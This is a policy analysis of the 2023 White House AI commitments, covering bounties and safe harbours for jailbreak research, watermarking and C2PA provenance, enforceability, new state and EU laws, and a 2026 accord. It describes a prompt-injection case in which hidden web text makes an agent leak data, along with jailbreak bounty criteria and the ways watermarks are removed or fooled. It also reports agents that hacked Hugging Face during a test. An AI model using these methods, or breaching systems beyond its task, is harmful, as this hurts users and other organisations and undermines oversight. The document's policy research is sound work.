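Longpre and colleagues argued that a bounty is of little use if a company can ban or sue the people it is meant to attract. In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection and Meta prohibited much of the work of testing a model's safeguards, including jailbreaking. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, and a researcher who lost an account might also be unable to do unrelated work.

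Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image company that had not signed the commitments, had suspended accounts during public interest research. Their one detailed case is that of the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended while he was investigating whether its system reproduced copyrighted images. Replacing the accounts cost him hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge how often signatories suspended researchers or why. They also acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and that their discussions left out people who had avoided such research altogether.

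Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher would therefore have to rely on the company's judgement when the two sides' interests were most at odds.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive the terms of service that prohibited their work. A court, not the company alone, could decide whether they had acted in good faith.
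- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension.

The first promise would protect researchers only from civil lawsuits by the company. In certain countries, generating some kinds of images is a crime even for a tester, and a company cannot waive criminal law. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in their policy proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

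OpenAI read an early draft of the first paper and, before it was published, extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained somewhat unclear. This is one of the few changes to outsiders' protection that can be traced to a particular proposal, and the wording of commitment 4 did not prompt it.

### Companies' reasons for restricting testing

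Companies prohibit jailbreaking mainly to deter misuse. Someone seeking help with a weapon sends much the same prompts as someone testing whether the model would give that help, and a company may not be able to tell the two apart. If researchers were exempt, someone who wanted the weapon could claim to be doing research.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did rather than what they called themselves. A person who kept a dangerous answer and never reported the flaw would break the disclosure rules and lose the protection. This is persuasive for lawsuits, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but less so for account suspensions, which are meant to stop harm while it is happening. By the time a reviewer found that someone had lied about being a researcher, that person might already have the information.

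Approval in advance would reduce this risk, but it could again let companies control who gets access, so Longpre and colleagues wanted independent organisations to do the approving. They had heard that researchers with contacts at OpenAI found it easier to get into its access programmes. Companies also choose the experts who test models before release, which raises the same concern about independence. CyberScoop reports that some members of OpenAI's red-teaming network take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

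### Bounties for unsafe behaviour by late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for reports of some failures that OpenAI excluded in 2023. Anthropic moved first, with an invitation-only programme for safety problems in its public models. It then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests) in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now sets the top reward at $35,000 but covers only biological threats. Accepted testers get free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's most advanced public one.

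OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. Much of it covers AI agents that act on a user's behalf. For example, a tester can earn a reward by hiding text on a web page that makes someone else's agent leak private data, provided the attack works at least half the time. That threshold is a practical way to deal with the difficulty of reproducing a model's failures. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

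OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks separately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which ran from April to June, required testers to find one prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
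| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways round account controls | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Private programme |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Software flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |

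The Safety Bug Bounty figure comes from Quinn, and the security rewards come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), which reported the increase in November. Reporting a software flaw can therefore earn more than 20 times as much as reporting a hijacked agent, even though an agent that leaks a user's files may do similar damage. None of the three safety programmes lists bias, self-replication or help with cyberattacks as a subject, although all are among the risks in commitment 1.

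Most evidence on the other signatories dates from the end of 2024, when Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each had one of the two kinds of scheme in commitment 4. By 2026 Meta's bounties covered catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the other companies may also have changed their terms.

Outside contests also reward people who find flaws. Fortune reported in October that the AI security company Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading developers' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Commitment 4 allows "contests, or prizes", but a developer would have a weak claim to credit for a contest it neither organised nor funded.

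### Whether companies fix and publish what they learn

Software flaws still have the clearest public record. OpenAI promises to list confirmed ones on a public page under CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security flaws, and to credit the people who reported them if they wish. Its Bugcrowd rules ask researchers to keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

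The biological bounties have no such time limit. Anthropic's testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic can keep and publish the data they submit indefinitely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme put all prompts, findings and communications under a similar agreement. Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak still works, especially if it also works on other companies' models, but much less so once the flaw is fixed everywhere. Without an end date, outsiders also can't use the prospect of publication to press a company for a fix, and coordinated disclosure depends on that pressure.

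Anthropic has published overall results. In one test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype of the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that a later public challenge drew 339 participants. One team found a universal jailbreak and another found a borderline one. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams. These results are evidence that a bounty can find what an earlier round missed, but they do not show how Anthropic dealt with each technique.

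Less is known about the safety reports OpenAI receives. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI does not disclose which reports it accepts or why. Without that information, a low number of payments could mean the products are safe, few people are looking, or OpenAI defines a valid report narrowly.

### Shared protection and shared reports

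In 2025, researchers and security specialists proposed an industry-wide reporting system in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its main proposals, as Cohen and Sherrets describe them in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, are a standard form for flaw reports, a safe harbour with clear rules for testers, and a central hub to collect reports and share them among organisations. The hub would be especially useful for jailbreaks that work on several models, since one report could reach every affected developer. Cohen and Sherrets co-wrote the paper and work for HackerOne, which sells bounty services, so they have a commercial interest in more outside testing.

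One part of the proposal has advanced. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith testing, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. HackerOne did not name any company that had adopted it. Its May 2026 record of an old Anthropic disclosure programme lists the general security safe harbour but has a blank field for the AI one. However, Anthropic (2026) had by then moved reports to a different programme, whose terms may differ.

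HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who wanted to check whether a jailbreak worked on five companies' models would need safe harbour from each of them. Reporting is also split by company. Anyone can send Anthropic a universal jailbreak through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), and OpenAI has its own channels. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, so one developer could pass a report to another, but the agreement gives the person who found the flaw no right to know whether anyone else has fixed it.

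## Marking AI-made images, video and sound

A model that passes every safety test can still produce a convincing fake photograph or recording. In commitment 5, the signatories promised to help people recognise such content. They may use watermarks, provenance data or both, and the choice matters because the two methods fail in different circumstances.

### How a watermark works

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its brightness and colour. Watermarking software changes many of these numbers by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. In a recording, the software makes similar changes to the sound wave.

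Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe three ways to add the pattern to an image:

- The software changes the pixel values directly, for example by setting the last binary digit of each, so that a brightness of 200 might become 201. This is simple, but later changes to the file easily destroy the pattern.
- The software converts the image into a set of coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does, and changes those instead. This needs more computing power but survives more editing.
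- The developer hides the pattern in the random noise from which many image generators start. The detector then works backwards from the finished picture to the noise.

Google DeepMind's SynthID, the best-known system, hides a signal in images, video, sound and text that a matching detector can read. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google designed the signal to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

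Editing weakens a watermark because each change disturbs part of the pattern. Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture, usually does more damage. The new version may look the same but carry little of the pattern. The detector can therefore only estimate how likely it is that the mark is present. Setting it to accept faint traces will make it wrongly flag some genuine photographs, but a stricter threshold will make it miss some edited fakes.

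A detector also recognises only the watermarks its developer designed it to find. Someone checking a picture of unknown origin might need a detector from every company that could have produced it. Companies have a reason to keep detectors private, since a forger with unlimited access could keep altering a picture until the detector no longer found the watermark. But the public then has to rely on the company to check for one.

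### How provenance metadata works

Software can also record an image's origin in the file, separately from the pixels. Photographers have long used such metadata for their names and copyright notices. Ordinary metadata is weak evidence because anyone can edit it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, therefore publishes a standard for signed records, known to the public as Content Credentials. The process has four steps:

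1. The generator writes a record of which system made the image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature against a list of trusted signers and recalculates the hash to see whether it still matches.

If someone edits the picture or the record, the check in step 4 fails. But the signature cannot stop anyone from deleting the record. A screenshot creates a new file with the picture and no record, and social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. An image without a record might therefore be a real photograph, the work of a generator that adds no records, or a marked image that has lost its record.

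Companies can combine the methods. A watermark can carry a code that leads a checker back to a deleted record. A fingerprint, a value calculated from the picture and stored in a database, can also lead back to the record, without changing the picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues consider the combination more robust, but its success depends on many companies taking part.

### The terms of commitment 5

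The White House text defines the promise in five ways:

- It covers only "audio or visual content".
- It applies to a company's publicly available systems "within scope introduced after the watermarking system is developed".
- Companies must develop tools or APIs (interfaces that let other software send queries) to determine whether their own system created a particular piece of content.
- The mark should identify the service or model, but "need not include any identifying user information".
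- Companies must work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" on a technical framework for telling users' content from AI's.

A company therefore did not have to mark the output of a generator already on sale. The commitment also sets no deadline for finishing the marking system, so a slow company could release several unmarked generators before the duty began.

The text does not specify who may use the detection tools. A company could build one and keep it for its own staff, although the commitment's heading refers to mechanisms that "enable users to understand" what they are seeing. The privacy clause allows companies to leave out information about users but does not forbid them to include it.

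The stated aim in the introduction to the July document is to make it easy to tell whether content "has been altered or generated by AI", but the commitment itself mentions only content "created" by a company's systems. It is unclear whether this includes a genuine photograph edited with an AI tool.

### Why text was left out

The White House did not explain why commitment 5 excludes text, but text is harder to mark. An image contains millions of numbers that software can adjust to embed a mark, while a short paragraph offers far fewer choices of wording.

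*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how text watermarks work. A language model writes one token at a time and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidates and scores each one using a secret key and the preceding text. A knockout tournament that favours higher scores then picks one. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores and checks whether the average is higher than chance would produce.

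Text watermarking works best on long passages, where the model has many suitable words to choose from, and poorly on code and short factual answers, where it has few. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two models with downloadable weights. On prose, it affected quality no more than changing the random starting point did. On code, detection was close to chance, and one model's rate of correct answers fell by three percentage points. Other research they cite found that text watermarks mostly survive light editing but are greatly weakened by paraphrasing or translation.

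OpenAI built a text watermark and explained in 2024 why it had not released it. Its reasons included that the mark was easy to get around and that, at scale, even a low error rate would cause many false accusations. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, for example, would lead to 10,000 false accusations for every million human-written essays. OpenAI also worried about non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing help.

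Commercial reasons may have mattered too. Google has marked text from Gemini since 2024, so the technique was usable within about a year of the commitments. When Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it would watermark all text from new Claude models, with no way to opt out, the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic said the mark did not reduce quality or identify users. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot yet check either claim on the deployed system. The drafters had a reasonable technical case for omitting text in July 2023, although the evidence does not show that this was their reason.

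### The order and the NIST report

Section 4.5 of Biden's order covered AI-made text, which commitment 5 did not. Under that section, NIST prepared a report on ways to mark and detect AI-made content. It released a draft on 29 April 2024 for comment until 2 June. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, approved of the draft's warning that "none of these techniques can be considered as comprehensive solutions" (CDT, 2024). The group expected the report to help government, industry and civil society plan their own measures.

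The final version of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) came out in November 2024. It surveys methods for recording where content came from, watermarking it, detecting synthetic content and testing the software that does these jobs. No company had a duty to adopt any of these methods.

The revocation of the executive order in January 2025 had little effect on the report, which NIST kept on its website, but it ended the plan for agencies to label the government's own content. The government lost a chance to test these methods on its own publications and give companies a common example to copy.

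### Why the high scores mean less than they seem to

In the 2025 compliance study by Wang and colleagues, the signatories scored highest on Commitment 5, averaging 92.2%. Fourteen of the 16 got all four points, eight of them automatically because they made no images or sound.

The other eight signatories averaged 83.9%. Apple scored zero, and the study's totals imply that Stability AI missed one point and the other six missed none. Apple and Stability AI were also the only two of the eight without a seat on C2PA's steering committee. Excluding Apple, the companies that make images or sound averaged about 96%, and their scores barely differed.

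This is partly because the points were fairly easy to earn. Companies got one point for working with others on standards, which a member of C2PA could easily show. The other points were for marking sound, marking images and video, and developing a detection tool. The researchers did not test whether ordinary output carried the marks or whether the marks survived an upload.

Meta received full marks, although Rijsbosch and colleagues reported in March 2025 that it had not shared the model that could detect the invisible watermark it claimed to add to its images. Meta could still have met the wording of the commitment, which requires a company to develop a detection tool but not to release it. About three years after signing the commitments, Meta launched a research demonstration of a tool for recognising images made with Meta AI, according to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code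 of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

Apple's zero may also be out of date, since PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* (August 2026) named Apple among the companies building ways to prove where content came from.

### What independent tests found

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators, most of them probably from companies that never signed the commitments. Only 38% adequately marked their output in a form that software can read, and only 8% visibly labelled deep fakes. The researchers attributed the low figures partly to the many customers who want pictures with no sign that AI made them. Large developers, however, have a reason to mark output, since training a new model on AI-made content can reduce the new model's quality.

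A mark also has to reach the viewer. The online publication Indicator tested this by posting AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, about a third. The second, in March 2026, used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The results are in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

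| Platform | Owner | Share of AI-made items labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | 67% |
| Pinterest | Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | Google | About 50% |
| TikTok | TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | Meta | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Three of the five platforms belong to signatories. Their results do not put the signatories in breach of commitment 5, which covers companies that generate content but places no duty on sites that display it. But without a platform's cooperation, a mark helps only people who already suspect that a picture is AI-made and know which tool to use.

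Labelling rates depended on the generator as well as the platform. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a commentary from a news media standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Everything they missed must therefore have come from Google's or Meta's tools. Google owns YouTube, so shared ownership did not solve the problem of reading and displaying marks.

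Evidence on whether the marks resist deliberate removal is thinner. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one. That is a poor result for the promise of "robust" mechanisms. The lack of detectors for the other seven is arguably worse, because three years after the first companies signed, members of the public still could not check for those companies' marks on their own.

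Adoption has grown quickly, at least among the largest companies. In May 2026 Google said SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). That total does not show what share of AI-made content carries a mark, so the agreements with other companies are a better sign of progress. OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean company Kakao agreed to use SynthID, and Nvidia will use it for video from one family of models. People can check for the mark in Google's Gemini app, and Google planned to add the check to its search engine and browser. If rivals share a watermark, people need fewer detectors, which brings the industry closer to the common framework in commitment 5.

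### From promise to law

Since August 2026, two laws have turned much of commitment 5 into a legal duty. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever the provider is based. California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators that are publicly accessible in the state.

| | Commitment 5 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
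| In force | July 2023 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 |
| Content | Images, video and sound | Images, video, sound and text | Images, video and sound |
| Systems | New public systems above the scope threshold | Generative AI systems in general | Any generative system publicly accessible in California |
| Type of mark | Watermark, provenance data or both | Any effective machine-readable mark, as far as technically feasible | Hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible |
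| Detection | Company must develop a tool | Others must be able to detect the mark | Free public tool |
| Penalty | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the EU law took effect, and gave providers of older systems extra time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The White House commitment exempted older systems permanently.

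Article 50 also requires professional users who publish AI-made content to visibly label deep fakes, and to label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has properly reviewed it. Checking spelling or grammar does not count as review, according to *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026). People who use AI for private purposes are exempt.

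The law leaves the method open, and the European Commission has approved a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google and Meta have warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse people. Both companies would benefit from simpler rules, but labelling only some fakes may also lead people to trust anything unlabelled.

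California passed its AI marking law in 2024 and later moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law did not cover text, which Mondaq's *From Disclosure To Detection* (2026) interprets as an implicit admission that text marking is not yet reliable. It originally applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

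SB 1000 kept the hidden disclosure, which must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It dropped the duty to also offer users a visible label. The free detection tool must let people upload a file or give a web address, and generally may not reveal personal information found in the content. A company can use another firm's tool and place reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse. These rules specify what a detector should do and who may use it much more precisely than commitment 5 does.

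The American and European rules also influenced each other. The academics who led work on the European marking rules credit California's act with an "instrumental role" in those rules, according to a press release from the office of the act's author, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

California also plans to regulate the platforms that performed badly in Indicator's audits. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than two million monthly users must detect and preserve provenance data in the files they carry, according to La Nación's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Certain makers of cameras and other recording devices will have their own duties from 1 January 2028.

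## Whether the promises still bind after the order's revocation

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he cancelled instructions to federal agencies, but the commitments had never been part of the order. Sixteen companies had made them in their own names, so only those companies could withdraw them, unless the expiry clause ended them first. No statute had required companies to keep them, so anyone who wanted to enforce them had to rely on general law, such as the rules against deceiving consumers.

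### What the signatories have said

In March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, complained that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the transparency pages of its website. Wang and colleagues had praised the company for such a page. TechCrunch reported the removal, and Anthropic gave the clearest statement from a signatory. It said that it remained committed to the promises, that the site still described its work on them, and that it would add a section showing where that work matched the commitments.

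The removal looked like a retreat because it came about six weeks after the revocation. Anthropic responded by reaffirming its commitments, but it had not announced the change and explained it only after outsiders noticed.

No signatory appears to have publicly renounced the commitments. Companies had little reason to, since a formal withdrawal would have drawn attention and saying nothing would not. Some companies did begin to present voluntary cooperation differently. In its March 2025 proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Voluntary cooperation would then protect companies from some binding rules, whereas the 2023 text had described the promises as a step toward such rules.

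### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce them

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers who interpreted it reasonably, and was important enough to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception even if the company signed no contract. It has long treated privacy policies as promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order about its privacy claims. The closest precedent is the Safe Harbor agreement, under which American companies could declare that they followed certain European privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC treated false claims of participation as deception and brought dozens of cases under the agreement and its successor, Privacy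 Shield.

The White House commitments would be harder for the FTC to enforce. Safe Harbor companies certified each year that they followed a detailed set of principles, so the FTC could check their claims against those principles. A signatory that promised to give "significant attention" to self-replication could say that almost any test was enough. It could also argue that its model fell outside the scope clause, or that few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer tests for biological weapons. Commitment 5 would be easier to enforce, because the FTC could check whether a company marks its images, and people rely on the marks.

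A recent statement would also be better evidence than the 2023 text. If Anthropic had stopped work on the promises after saying in March 2025 that it remained committed to them, the FTC could have cited the company's own current claim. So it matters whether companies keep such statements on their websites.

The FTC has not publicly brought a case based on the commitments, and its investigation of OpenAI began shortly before the company signed them. It has acted against false claims about what AI products can do. In April 2025, for example, it brought a case against Workado, which advertised an AI-writing detector as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, tests found 53% accuracy on general text. A measurable claim like that is much easier to challenge than a promise to prioritize research.

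Even a successful case would probably not lead to an immediate fine. The FTC normally settles a first deception case with an order, and the company pays penalties only if it then breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to recover money for consumers. State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws, which often allow penalties for a first violation.

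Investors may be able to act too. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that lied to investors about keeping its safety promises could face claims under securities law.

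### State and European laws on the same subjects

The expiry clause keeps the promises in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Biden's order is a poor candidate for such regulation because Commerce never finished its reporting rule. Since then, several governments have passed laws on frontier models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as the interim threshold in Biden's order. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

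- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with a summary of their risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

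SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Companies still write the frameworks, so California has largely made enforceable the promises that companies chose themselves. A company may weaken its framework, but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

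New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which California does not require.

In the European Union, duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers models down to about GPT-4's size.

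Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Seven White House signatories have signed it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

| No. | Promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team models | Framework must cover tests for catastrophic risk; nothing on bias | Adversarial testing required |
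| 2 | Share information on risks | Incident reports to the state | Incident reports to regulators |
| 3 | Protect weights | Framework must describe protections | Adequate cybersecurity required |
| 4 | Reward reports of flaws | None; protects employees who raise concerns | No bounty duty |
| 5 | Label AI-made sound and images | None; a separate state law applies | Required, and extends to text |
| 6 | Publish reports | Required with each new frontier model | Mostly confidential documents; public summary of training data |
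| 7 | Research societal risks | None | No direct duty |
| 8 | Help with society's greatest challenges | No duty on companies | No duty on companies |

### Applying the expiry clause

If "regulations" means federal rules, nothing has expired. The draft that Gulf News described in 2023, which mentioned Congress, pointed that way.

If "regulations" in the commitments' expiry clause includes state and European statutes, whether the promises still stand depends on whether they expire together or one at a time. If they expire together, they are probably still in effect. Laws now cover labelling and large parts of testing, weight security and public reporting, but none requires companies to offer bug bounties or research bias and privacy. At most five of the eight subjects have a close legal counterpart, and the laws apply only to companies that are large enough.

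If each promise is judged separately, some may have expired for some signatories. OpenAI must label images under European and Californian law, so it could argue that commitment 5 no longer binds it. Salesforce probably has no model above California's threshold, so SB 53 would not end its promise of public reports. The same document would then bind its 16 signatories to different promises, and those promises could change when a company trained a larger model.

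The first version is the more natural reading, because the clause refers to the commitments as a whole. A company that wanted to leave could still do so easily, since the clause states only what signatories "intend". The status of the state laws is also uncertain, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The clause does not address what happens to an expired promise if a court strikes down the law that replaced it.

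For the largest developers, the laws already matter more than the promises. SB 53 sets a deadline for reports, which commitment 6 never did. If a company now released a covered model and published its report 87 days later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it would break the law. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Duball, a class action over the breach cites SB 53 in arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence, though its main claim rests on a state computer fraud law.

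### The federal return to voluntary measures

The federal government has moved away from compulsory reporting. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asks developers to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service points out, but gave agencies until 1 August to do so. The National Security Agency leads work on a classified benchmark that decides which models qualify, based on their cyberattack and defence abilities. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has submitted a model that meets the test.

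Biden's order made reporting compulsory, but officials mostly received paperwork. Trump's order lets them examine the model itself, which is more useful for finding flaws, but a developer can refuse. The order is also narrower. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as keeping models in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Other developers may have concluded that it was safer to cooperate early, though the order does not require companies to obtain a licence or approval before release.

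### What the 2026 accord asks for

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and he told federal agencies that day to use it.

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which has four layers:

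1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

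| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 6, five of which signed in 2023 |
| Subjects | Testing, information sharing, security, labelling, public reports, research | Internal controls and audits |
| Stage | Mostly public release | Training and deployment |
| Outside role | Experts test major releases | Auditor checks the company's controls |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant release in scope | None in the quoted text |
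| Deadlines | None | None in the text; officials and companies added dates in December |
| Relation to law | Lasts until similar regulations are in force | Measures might later become law |
| Penalty | None | None |

Eleven of the 2023 signatories did not sign Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting, but their companies' names are missing from the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both develop large models, so their absence leaves a gap in the accord's coverage.

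The accord applies while a company is still training a model, an important improvement on the 2023 text, whose commitments 1 and 6 centre on public releases. It is also worded more firmly, since the companies "are committed" to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and it has no expiry clause.

The accord's weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" rather than whether they are good enough, so a weak control that works as designed could pass. Business Standard notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company chooses both. The quoted text does not cover model weights, bug bounties or labelling, or require the company to publish the auditor's findings.

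### Whether outside experts will work inside the companies

Reports differ on what the third layer requires. Sanger wrote that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle, and that this went beyond Biden's agreement. The accord's text as quoted by The Western Journal contains no such promise, and the AP and Hindustan Times summaries list the same four layers without it. A yearly visit from an external auditor could satisfy the quoted text.

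Sanger may have combined the accord with a separate plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded experts in an essay a few weeks earlier. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's and can see training, release decisions and safety practices. Anthropic was also discussing pilot projects with METR.

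An embedded evaluator could notice a problem while people were still deciding what to do about it. But Anthropic's partner is sharing the cost of the work, and the field has no agreed rules on access, reporting or funding. According to dpa-AFX, Anthropic suggested that pooled industry money or government support might eventually pay for evaluations.

### The arguments over the accord

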